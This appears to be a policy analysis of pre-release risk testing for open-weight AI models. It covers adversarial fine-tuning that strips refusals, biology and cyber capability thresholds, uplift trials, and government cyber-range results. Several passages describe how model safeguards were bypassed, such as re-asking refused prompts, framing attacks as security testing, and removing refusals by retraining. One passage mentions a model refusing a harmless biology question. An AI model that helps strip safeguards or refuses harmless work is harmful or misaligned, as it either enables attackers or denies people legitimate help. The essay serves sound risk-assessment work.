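That conclusion seems reasonable for a model released in August 2025. OpenAI had better training methods than most attackers, and its cyber model still barely improved. But OpenAI's researchers warned that small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then probably need new approaches, such as safeguards that resist modification.

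### How a worst-case test can be too weak

An evaluator has to decide how much money and skill to assume the attacker has. If the assumed budget is too low, the test misses what a well-funded group could do. It can also miss retraining by people who mean no harm. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's threat model excluded that case.

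The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, argues that the largest open models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. But it notes that a single modified copy can spread to many users. A budget based on a typical attacker is therefore too low. The evaluator should consider the best-funded person who might share a modified copy, whether or not that person intends harm.

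Testers with a small budget would still have found much of the danger that the biology tests revealed in gpt-oss, because most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. This may not be true of other models. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively before the test, so an attacker had less to gain from further training than they might with a model whose developer had trained it less.

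Weak tools can also hide a model's abilities. On CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. If a prompt can make that much difference, better software around the model could plausibly make more. OpenAI acknowledges that its setup was basic and that other researchers had got better results by having agents delegate tasks to one another.

A model may also fail a test because it was trained on too little expert data, which a determined attacker could supply. OpenAI's cyber training set, for example, covered cryptography well but had no examples of real zero-day flaws. OpenAI also suggests that further training on the hazardous documents it had filtered out of gpt-oss's original data might have added more than reinforcement learning did.

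Evaluators can also allow too few attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models get in attacks on simulated corporate networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full-length run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $1,000 buys about 21 runs with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek. The average result of ten runs could therefore understate the danger from an attacker who needs only one run to succeed.

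Most tests are also proxies, questions or puzzles that stand in for part of an attack, and they usually leave out the person who would use the model. This can make a test understate the danger. When gpt-oss gave up on a promising approach in a cyber exercise, an experienced hacker could have told it to continue. In biology, a test may instead overstate the danger, because a novice may be unable to carry out instructions that the model gets right. Laboratory trials measure more directly what novices can do with a model's help, but a developer could hardly run a new trial for every modified version. A practical compromise would be to use proxies to find the most dangerous version, then test that one with people.

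An evaluator also has to allow for progress after the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a research survey, notes that fine-tuning on a few examples and iterative reasoning have raised models' abilities well above the advertised level. It adds that researchers do not understand these hidden abilities well in open models.

Suppose a developer's limit is 50 points on a test, and the best modified version of its model scores 45 on the day of release. If better methods add 8 points over the next year, the model will be over the limit and the developer won't be able to withdraw it. To allow for this, the developer would have needed a margin of 8 points, which means holding back any model that scored above 42. The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework also calls for precautions at lower levels of capability for open models than for closed ones. However,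 the right size for the margin is hard to know. Random error is another reason to have one, since some of OpenAI's confidence intervals were several percentage points wide.

### Few developers have published such tests

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Other companies may have run such tests privately, but outsiders can't use unpublished results to judge a release. The survey also found little infrastructure for testing modified models. OpenAI published only an outline of its method to avoid helping attackers, but this also makes the test harder for other developers to repeat.

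CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities, its safeguards or its resistance to hijacking, where an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Yet Z.ai and Concordia AI later wrote in a framework that worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning is a necessary step before an open release.

According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the Chinese government research institute CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025 and put nine of them in its medium-risk category. But CAICT anonymised most of its reported results, so they are of limited use to someone deciding whether a particular model is safe to publish.

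### What government evaluators found

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, compared three of the company's models with four US models on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models lagged the US models in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. That November, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI considered only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

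Independent tests can correct a developer's own figures. DeepSeek's results for its V4 Pro model suggested that it was about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI tested the model in April 2026 on benchmarks CAISI had chosen in advance, some of them not public, and found that it was about eight months behind. The evaluation covered capabilities and cost but not safeguards.

By the summer, the results on cyberattacks were more worrying. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February 2026. AISI found the same on short cyber tasks, but on its simulated networks GLM-5.2 only matched the older Opus 4.5. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past those refusals by asking again.

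The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, a few days before the company planned to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. GLM-5.2 had averaged 11, and the best US models had averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

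The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model did not lose points for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and provides initial access. In 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models achieved it in 20 of the tasks on average.

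These evaluations are useful, but they don't test the worst case. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' abilities and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. In cybersecurity, refusals made little difference to the scores, so the main unknown is how much further training and better tools would raise them.

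The biology results are much less conclusive. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. The results therefore give little indication of how much a version without refusals would help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

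## A capability threshold for biology

After a worst-case test, the developer still has to decide which scores are too high for an open release. Most large developers use a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which they must add safeguards or withhold the model. A threshold of "helps with biological weapons" would be too vague, because a model that explains how viruses spread helps a little, as does a textbook.

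### What a threshold has to specify

A threshold needs to state who the model would help, what they could then make, how much help would cross the threshold, and what baseline the developer will measure that help against. These choices can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a known agent from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and a trained team's chance from 20 to 30 per cent. A rule against doubling anyone's chance would block the release because of the novice, while a rule against adding more than 5 percentage points would block it because of the team. The team's gain in percentage points is 100 times the novice's, so if both are making the same agent, novices add more expected harm than trained teams only if they make more than 100 times as many attempts.

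Meta lists three chemical and biological outcomes it wants to prevent, labelled CB 1 to CB 3. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a level called High. Anthropic has two levels called CB-1 and CB-2, which do not correspond to Meta's outcomes.

| Level or outcome | Who gets the help | What they could make |
|---|---|---|
| Meta CB 1 | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Known weapons of medium impact |
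| Meta CB 2 | Well-resourced groups with high skill | High-impact weapons equivalent to known agents |
| Meta CB 3 | Skilled groups with extensive resources | High-impact biological weapons with new capabilities |
| OpenAI High | Novices | Known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Stronger groups, such as teams with expert support | Novel chemical or biological weapons |

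All three companies rely on judgement to decide how much help is too much. Meta asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to an attack, while OpenAI looks for meaningful help and Anthropic for significant help. Where possible, Meta compares a model's scores with those of experts in the field, reasoning that a model at expert level removes an existing bottleneck.

The baselines are clearer. Meta counts an outcome only if the people in question could not achieve it at that scale or cost using existing tools without general-purpose AI. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Both are close to the no-AI baseline, so a model doesn't fall below the threshold merely because a rival's model is equally dangerous.

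### Which levels an open release must stay below

A company can let a closed model cross the lower levels and rely on safeguards. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Meta allows itself to deploy a model it rates High if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". For example, it would want the model to refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a set of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40 per cent under typical attacks on its safeguards.

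Those refusal rates mean little for an open model, since an attacker can train the refusals away. Unless some other safeguard in the weights survives tampering, an open model has to be below the threshold without safeguards. Meta's rules have a similar effect. Meta rates a model Critical if the model would uniquely enable an attack and the company cannot reduce that risk in the planned form of release. The same model could therefore be rated High if offered through an API and Critical if its weights are released.

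An openly released model has to stay below every level in the table, since anyone from a beginner to a state laboratory can download it. Meta's CB 1, OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 cover the largest group of possible attackers. These attackers gain the most from a model that can replace an expert. The other levels cover far fewer people, who could do much more damage.

A model may become dangerous when used by experts before it can help novices, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Anthropic's doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 concerned state programmes, not beginners. A developer that tests only whether its model helps novices could miss the first level the model crosses.

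### Tests on a computer

The best-known measure of dangerous biological skill is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed. The scoring is strict because a person has to pick out all the correct statements from a list. Hindustan Times reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test. The latest models in its report scored 55 to 61 per cent, about as well as teams of top virologists. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

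Other tests measure whether a model can act on such knowledge. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents tasks that require both biology and programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In a separate demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled pieces of DNA.

A model's score doesn't show what a person could do with the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had several language models with novices who had only the internet. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per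 cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

That is a large effect, but the starting point was low. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5 to about 17 per cent. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not making full use of the models. This suggests that the danger could grow as people learn to use the models, even if the models do not improve.

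Safeguards didn't seem to hinder the participants much. Nearly 90 per cent reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm. If that is typical of models with safeguards, publishing an equally capable model adds less risk than a developer would expect if they compared it with a closed model that always refuses.

These tests are most useful when a model does badly. A model that can't explain why an experiment failed is unlikely to guide a beginner through an experiment, but a high score doesn't show that a beginner could follow the model's advice. Meta says it uses its first round of tests this way, as sensitive checks that can show an absence of risk and otherwise lead to closer study. But many models now do well on such tests, including the open models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss, so the tests can rule out risk for fewer and fewer releases.

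### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the second group is a fair stand-in for people using an open model of the same ability.

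The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone, without instructions, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

Four people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. In the language-model group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet-only group, which fell just short of significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates for that task were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the difference was significant. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team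 tracked, more people reached the step with language models than without them.

Because so few people finished, the team pooled all the tasks in a further analysis after the trial. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues conclude that the benefit was probably modest and that effects above about 2.6 times are unlikely.

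The participants' own views fit this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Over the eight weeks, people with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

### What the trial can say about a catastrophe

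The trial was too small to answer its main question reliably. The team planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, but at the rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend that did not reach statistical significance. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

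It also measured only part of an attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, combine the tasks into one project or use the result. A real attacker would face these obstacles, and a model might help with some but not others.

The hardest problem is that a catastrophe needs only one success. Suppose a trial gave 77 people a model and a much harder task, and all of them failed. The true success rate could still be nearly 4 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. With the 40 attempts a year assumed in the earlier examples, that rate would mean one or two successes a year. Trials like this can detect help that makes ordinary people much more capable, but they are almost useless for detecting a small rise in the success rate of the few most talented and determined people.

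### Newer models and trained users

The models in the trial are now over a year old, and a later analysis suggests that their age mattered. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with the models, as *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports. The models often gave incorrect advice, so both bad advice and a lack of practical skill held participants back. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

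This affects how reassuring the trial is. Better models may not help novices much if they fail for lack of manual skill, but if the advice is wrong, each new generation of models will correct some of the errors. Hong and colleagues had already seen signs of bad advice, since models often made mistakes on the DNA task, and they warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. Still, better advice doesn't guarantee better laboratory results, and only another trial could show how much it improves them.

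Trained users seem to gain more, at least in written planning. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) that people with PhD-level training did 1.97 times as well with the model as without it on a planning task about reconstructing a virus. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), experts with models scored 0.64 on their plans for a biological attack, compared with 0.37 for experts with the internet alone, though no plan was fully workable. These were the company's own tests of written plans, and they provide little evidence about laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that the size of the benefit may depend on how much the user already knows.

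All of these human studies used closed models. Some evidence suggests that the best open models now match or exceed the closed models of mid-2025. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded several models' reports on a harmless technical question. Two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each scored 85 per cent in their strongest settings, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 75 per cent. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. One question graded by one person is weak evidence, but the refusal shows why ordinary biologists may want an open model.

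### The case for a strict threshold

Some biosecurity researchers have opposed open release of highly capable models since at least 2023, when Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues published their MIT study. Kapoor and his co-authors later criticised the study for omitting a comparison with the internet. This criticism weakened the study's evidence about one early model, but not the underlying argument, which is about how bad a single successful attack could be.

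RAND (2026) plans for events at least ten times as deadly as the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused 7 million confirmed deaths. Steph Guerra, who led the work, points out that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. Such diseases are deadly and spread easily, and few people are immune to them. RAND worries that AI will let more people learn how to make such a pathogen, help them evade biosecurity controls, and make new pathogen designs possible.

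In the formula E[H] = N × P × h, small changes in P matter when h is very large. Suppose one group every ten years tries to start a pandemic, and a successful attempt would kill 70 million people. A model that raises the group's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point would add 7,000 expected deaths a year. The figures for attempts and success are invented, but the example shows why a researcher can think an attack is very unlikely to succeed and still oppose a release.

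Defence is also slower in biology than in computing. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines within days. A new vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, then given to people one at a time, while the disease spreads. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it has been released, and the same is true of openly released model weights.

Testing models has also made researchers more worried. Experts who advise AI companies told the New York Times that widely available chatbots had given them detailed information on turning pathogens into weapons, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". This matters because the laboratory trial's results may have been weak because novices don't know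 what to ask. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a powerful model gives intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people", and that if many such people can easily kill millions, one of them eventually will, as quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and co-authors, notes that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted biological attack as a credible concern.

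### Skill, materials and intent

The main reply is that the hard part has always been practical skill and judgement, not information. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, where people learn from a mentor and from many small failures. Even moving liquid with a pipette, the most basic task, takes practice. Hindustan Times notes that a textbook alone can't teach someone the judgement to work out what went wrong in a delicate experiment. It quotes Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, as saying that releasing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

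Each of the other steps is an obstacle too. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the example of an attack with seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of working. If a model made one step certain to work, the attack's chance of success would only double, from about 0.8 to 1.6 per cent. She thinks that AI helps substantially with finding materials but that the later steps are mostly physical. This would explain why people with decades of experience and institutional support have done most of the work on biological weapons.

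Few people want to do it, either. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that studies long-term risks, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. People with the motive rarely also have the expertise and resources. If so, N is very small, and a model that makes many harmless people more capable adds almost nothing to the risk. According to a Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting on enikos.gr, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, calls the net effect of current chatbots on biosecurity relatively limited.

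The argument about skill counts fairly strongly against the claim that a 2025 chatbot could turn a random person into a bioterrorist. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that real uplift occurs only when a model raises a novice's practical skill to competence. By that standard, the Active Site trial found little uplift.

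The need for laboratory skill is a weaker argument for publishing future models. Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio (2026) write in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. In the trial, more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells in eight weeks, although the organisers had expected that task to be hard. Attackers who lack skill can also hire people who have it, and eventually perhaps use robots. Nor does the need for skill stop trained biologists, who already have it.

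Intent is harder to assess. The rarity of past attacks is good evidence that few people have had both motive and means, but weaker evidence of how many had the motive and gave up because they lacked the means. A capable open model could help these people. More people might also try if making a weapon looked easier, so N could rise along with P.

### Whether screening DNA orders would do more

Some people doubt that withholding models is worthwhile and would rather rely on screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the earlier example of marginal risk, withholding a new model kept an attacker's chance of success at 1.5 per cent instead of 1.8. If every attack needed synthetic DNA and screening stopped half of the attackers, screening would cut the chance from 1.8 to 0.9 per cent, a reduction three times as large. Researchers could also use the new model.

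The comparison falsely assumes that every attack needs synthetic DNA. Olvera notes that some natural organisms don't require DNA assembly. Screening could also stop far fewer than half the attackers if some suppliers don't take part or attackers learn to evade it. RAND treats AI help with evasion as a separate category of risk for this reason, and recommends nine overlapping defences because none is reliable alone.

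Screening synthetic DNA orders probably protects more per unit of cost than withholding a model that is only slightly better than existing open ones. A developer can't assume the same for a much more capable model, because the extra risk is larger and screening may not stop it. It also can't require other companies to screen. In June 2026, scientists and AI executives signed an open letter asking for stricter controls on synthetic DNA, according to enikos.gr. The United States has since imposed new rules on orders, which Homeland Security Newswire says drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. A developer could account for such rules in its estimate of P once they work, but should be careful about counting on them in advance.

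### A rule that a developer could apply

A developer could try to work backwards from the harm it is willing to accept. If the limit is L expected deaths a year and the number of attempts stays the same, the largest acceptable increase in the chance of success is:

ΔP = L / (N × h)

Suppose L is 100. For a weapon that would kill 1,000 people, with five attempts a year, ΔP is 2 percentage points. If the starting rate were about 5 per cent, a trial would need more than 2,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. For the pandemic in the earlier example, with 70 million deaths and one attempt every ten years, ΔP is about one in 70,000, which is too small for any trial to detect.

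The developer therefore can't set a precise threshold for the worst cases and has to use rougher evidence. If the best modified version of a model scores well below experts on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, publishing the model's weights seems reasonable as far as biology is concerned. If it scores higher but is no better than existing open models modified in the same way, the release adds little risk, though it should still count towards a shared ceiling.

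The decision is difficult when a model beats both the experts and the existing open models. The developer should then run trials with trained biologists as well as novices, and keep the weights closed until it has the results. If the model helps either group a lot, that would be a reason not to release the weights. A small or uncertain effect would not show that the model was safe, but the developer could reasonably weigh it against the benefits of release, with a stricter standard for pathogens that can spread from person to person.

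This rule would prevent the release of some models that would never have caused an attack. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher who designs biological systems with AI, told the New York Times that the same tools have both good and harmful uses. Other scientists warned that tighter limits could slow medical research. Less is lost if vetted researchers can still use the model through a closed service, but a service that refuses harmless questions, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, is less useful to them than the weights would be.

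### Models that design biological sequences

The thresholds above mainly concern language models. Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences and produce new ones, much as a chatbot produces text. Their risks differ because they do little for a novice but could help an expert make something that does not exist in nature. The relevant levels are Meta's CB 3 and Anthropic's CB-2.

In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, announced that the design models Evo 1 and Evo 2 had helped compose complete, working genomes. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs became viruses that infect and kill bacteria. Such viruses are harmless to people and might help treat infections, but the result shows that a model can design a complete, working virus. The New York Times found that experts worry more about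 such models than about current chatbots.

A threshold based on size or computing power would miss some dangerous models. Hindustan Times notes that a fairly small model can design new viruses after further training on detailed biological data. A small model is also cheaper for an attacker to run and modify than a large language model.

The developers of Evo published its weights but left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, so that the model would be bad at designing them. This omission does little damage to research on bacteria, and nobody can simply switch it off as they could a refusal, but it makes research on vaccines and natural outbreaks harder. The protection can also be temporary. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans and partly restored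 the missing ability. Partial recovery on prediction tests does not show that the model could design a working weapon, but an attacker with expertise and suitable data could try the same thing. A developer therefore has to test such a model after training it further on the excluded data.

Language models are making design models easier to use. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that AI agents can increasingly run parts of the design process themselves. This gives more people access to the tools, lets experts try far more designs, and helps people remove the tools' safeguards. A language model and a design model that are each below a threshold might cross it when used together. Meta lists using these design tools among the abilities that could lead to its CB 2 and CB 3 outcomes, so a test of an open language model for those outcomes should give it access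 to the best open design models.

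## A capability threshold for cyberattacks

Under the biological rule, a developer keeps a model's weights closed while the model outperforms both experts and existing open models, at least until trials show how much the model helps people. A developer who applied the same rule to hacking would hold back many of the models that security teams most want. The rule would also prevent less harm than it does in biology, because cyberattacks differ from biological attacks in ways that affect N, P and h.

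### Why the biological rule doesn't transfer

Attackers and defenders need the same skill to find a security flaw. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to assemble a dangerous biological virus, but every software company needs to know where its code is weak. GLM-5.2 appealed to both attackers and defenders. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the software company Graphistry called it the first open-weight model they would recommend for a "frontier-like" cybersecurity experience. Hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round its safeguards. A release can therefore lower expected harm as well as raise it. If defenders use the model to fix flaws, P falls for every attacker, including those who use other tools.

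Most cyberattacks also do far less damage than a pandemic. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. It had to help with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant, about 4 per cent of all reports.

A numerical limit is more practical when h, the harm from each successful attack, is smaller. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a year, each success causes $1 million in losses, and the developer will accept $100 million a year in extra losses. The formula ΔP = L / (N × h) then allows the chance of success to rise by one percentage point. Testers can detect a rise that large by running a few thousand automated attacks. The limit for a pandemic pathogen was much smaller, at about one in 70,000.

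Because attacks are frequent, people can also check a forecast after the release. With about 1,800 reports a year, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 5 per cent, so a 10 per cent rise would be noticeable if people kept reporting the same share of attacks. Linking the rise to a particular model is harder. When Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in, it did not know which model had driven the attack, and OpenAI did not identify its own models until days later. A record of many small attacks also gives little idea of how bad the worst one could be.

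### Unpatched systems and cheap attacks

Other features of cyberattacks favour a stricter threshold. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that connects language models to hacking tools and directs them through an intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The program lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and lets small groups run several at once. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another attack, on customers of a backup service, made it possible to access more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts.

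ARTEX is particularly good at finding systems that nobody watches closely, such as supplier portals and old services. Some of these systems are very important. ITPro notes that the energy sector still has many legacy systems that were not designed to be connected to the internet, and that older operational equipment can be difficult to patch.

The FBI found that attackers mostly ran ARTEX with Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which were cheap and had no observable guardrails when attackers presented the work as security testing. This weakens RUSI's earlier reassurance that most documented criminal activity used closed models. But ARTEX connects to outside model providers, so some attackers may have used DeepSeek's hosted service, which would have been available even if the company had kept its weights private.

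Attackers can also afford failed attempts. The evaluation company Vals ran models against simulated company networks. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. An attacker could make at least 15 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of the most expensive GPT-6 Sol attempt.

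Defenders need to be much more reliable than attackers. If a company's systems have 20 exploitable flaws and its staff have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, they have an 88 per cent chance of missing at least one. To bring that below 10 per cent, they would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of finding each flaw. An attacker still has to find what they missed, but a cheap model makes it easier to keep looking.

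ARTEX's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October because of the abuse. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that the tool kept spreading through modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition. A developer who regretted publishing a model's weights would have the same problem.

### Meta's outcomes and OpenAI's levels

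Meta defines its cyber thresholds by three outcomes it wants to prevent. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework instead sets its thresholds at two levels of ability, High and Critical.

| Outcome or level | What the model would make possible |
|---|---|
| Meta Cyber 1 | Cheaper or easier attacks that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, in places with security typical of their kind |
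| Meta Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software, with the same scale of harm |
| Meta Cyber 3 | Fraud, extortion and scams on a scale that causes the same level of harm |
| OpenAI High | Automated attacks from start to finish on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI Critical | Working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or new attack strategies carried out against hardened targets from only a high-level goal |

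Meta is more specific about Cyber 2 than about the others. The flaws should take a team of human experts at least a month to find, and the model has to find and exploit them at significantly less cost or in significantly less time than people could without frontier AI. Meta's examples for Cyber 1 include holding a company's systems to ransom and stealing all its critical intellectual property.

OpenAI's levels are easier to test because they describe what a model can do, and evaluators can build a hardened network and see whether the model can break into it. Meta's outcomes are closer to the harm that a release decision should prevent, but those outcomes don't occur on a test network, so Meta has to infer them from the model's abilities. "Significant financial loss" could cover anything from a ransom paid by one company to a banking crisis, so Meta would need to state an amount for a decision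 about catastrophes.

The two companies also treat fraud differently. Meta counts scams because a model could manage tens of thousands of fake accounts and move the stolen money without finding a software flaw. A model could therefore reach Meta's Cyber 3 level while remaining below OpenAI's High level.

For an open release, OpenAI's High level is more relevant than its Critical level, for the same reason as in biology. A developer who withheld weights only at Critical would already have published a model that automates attacks on reasonably hardened networks.

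### What closed models have reached

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, takes 32 steps to complete. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, it succeeded in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By July, UK AISI and CAISI had counted four publicly released closed models that had finished The Last Ones, the best two of which had succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

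OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026. In December, AISI published independent evidence of what such a model can do, using a harder test called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the test network has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no deliberately planted way in. The network represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for office work, administration and research, and software that monitors each computer for attacks. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems but did not tell them how.

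Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

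These results come close to OpenAI's description of Critical, since the models devised new techniques from a high-level goal. But a configuration error let them reach internal services they should have had to break into first, although they had no login details. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and one group of Windows protections, and nobody was watching for intruders. Meta's list of abilities for Cyber 1 includes attacking a hardened network without triggering detections, which Zero Energy did not test.

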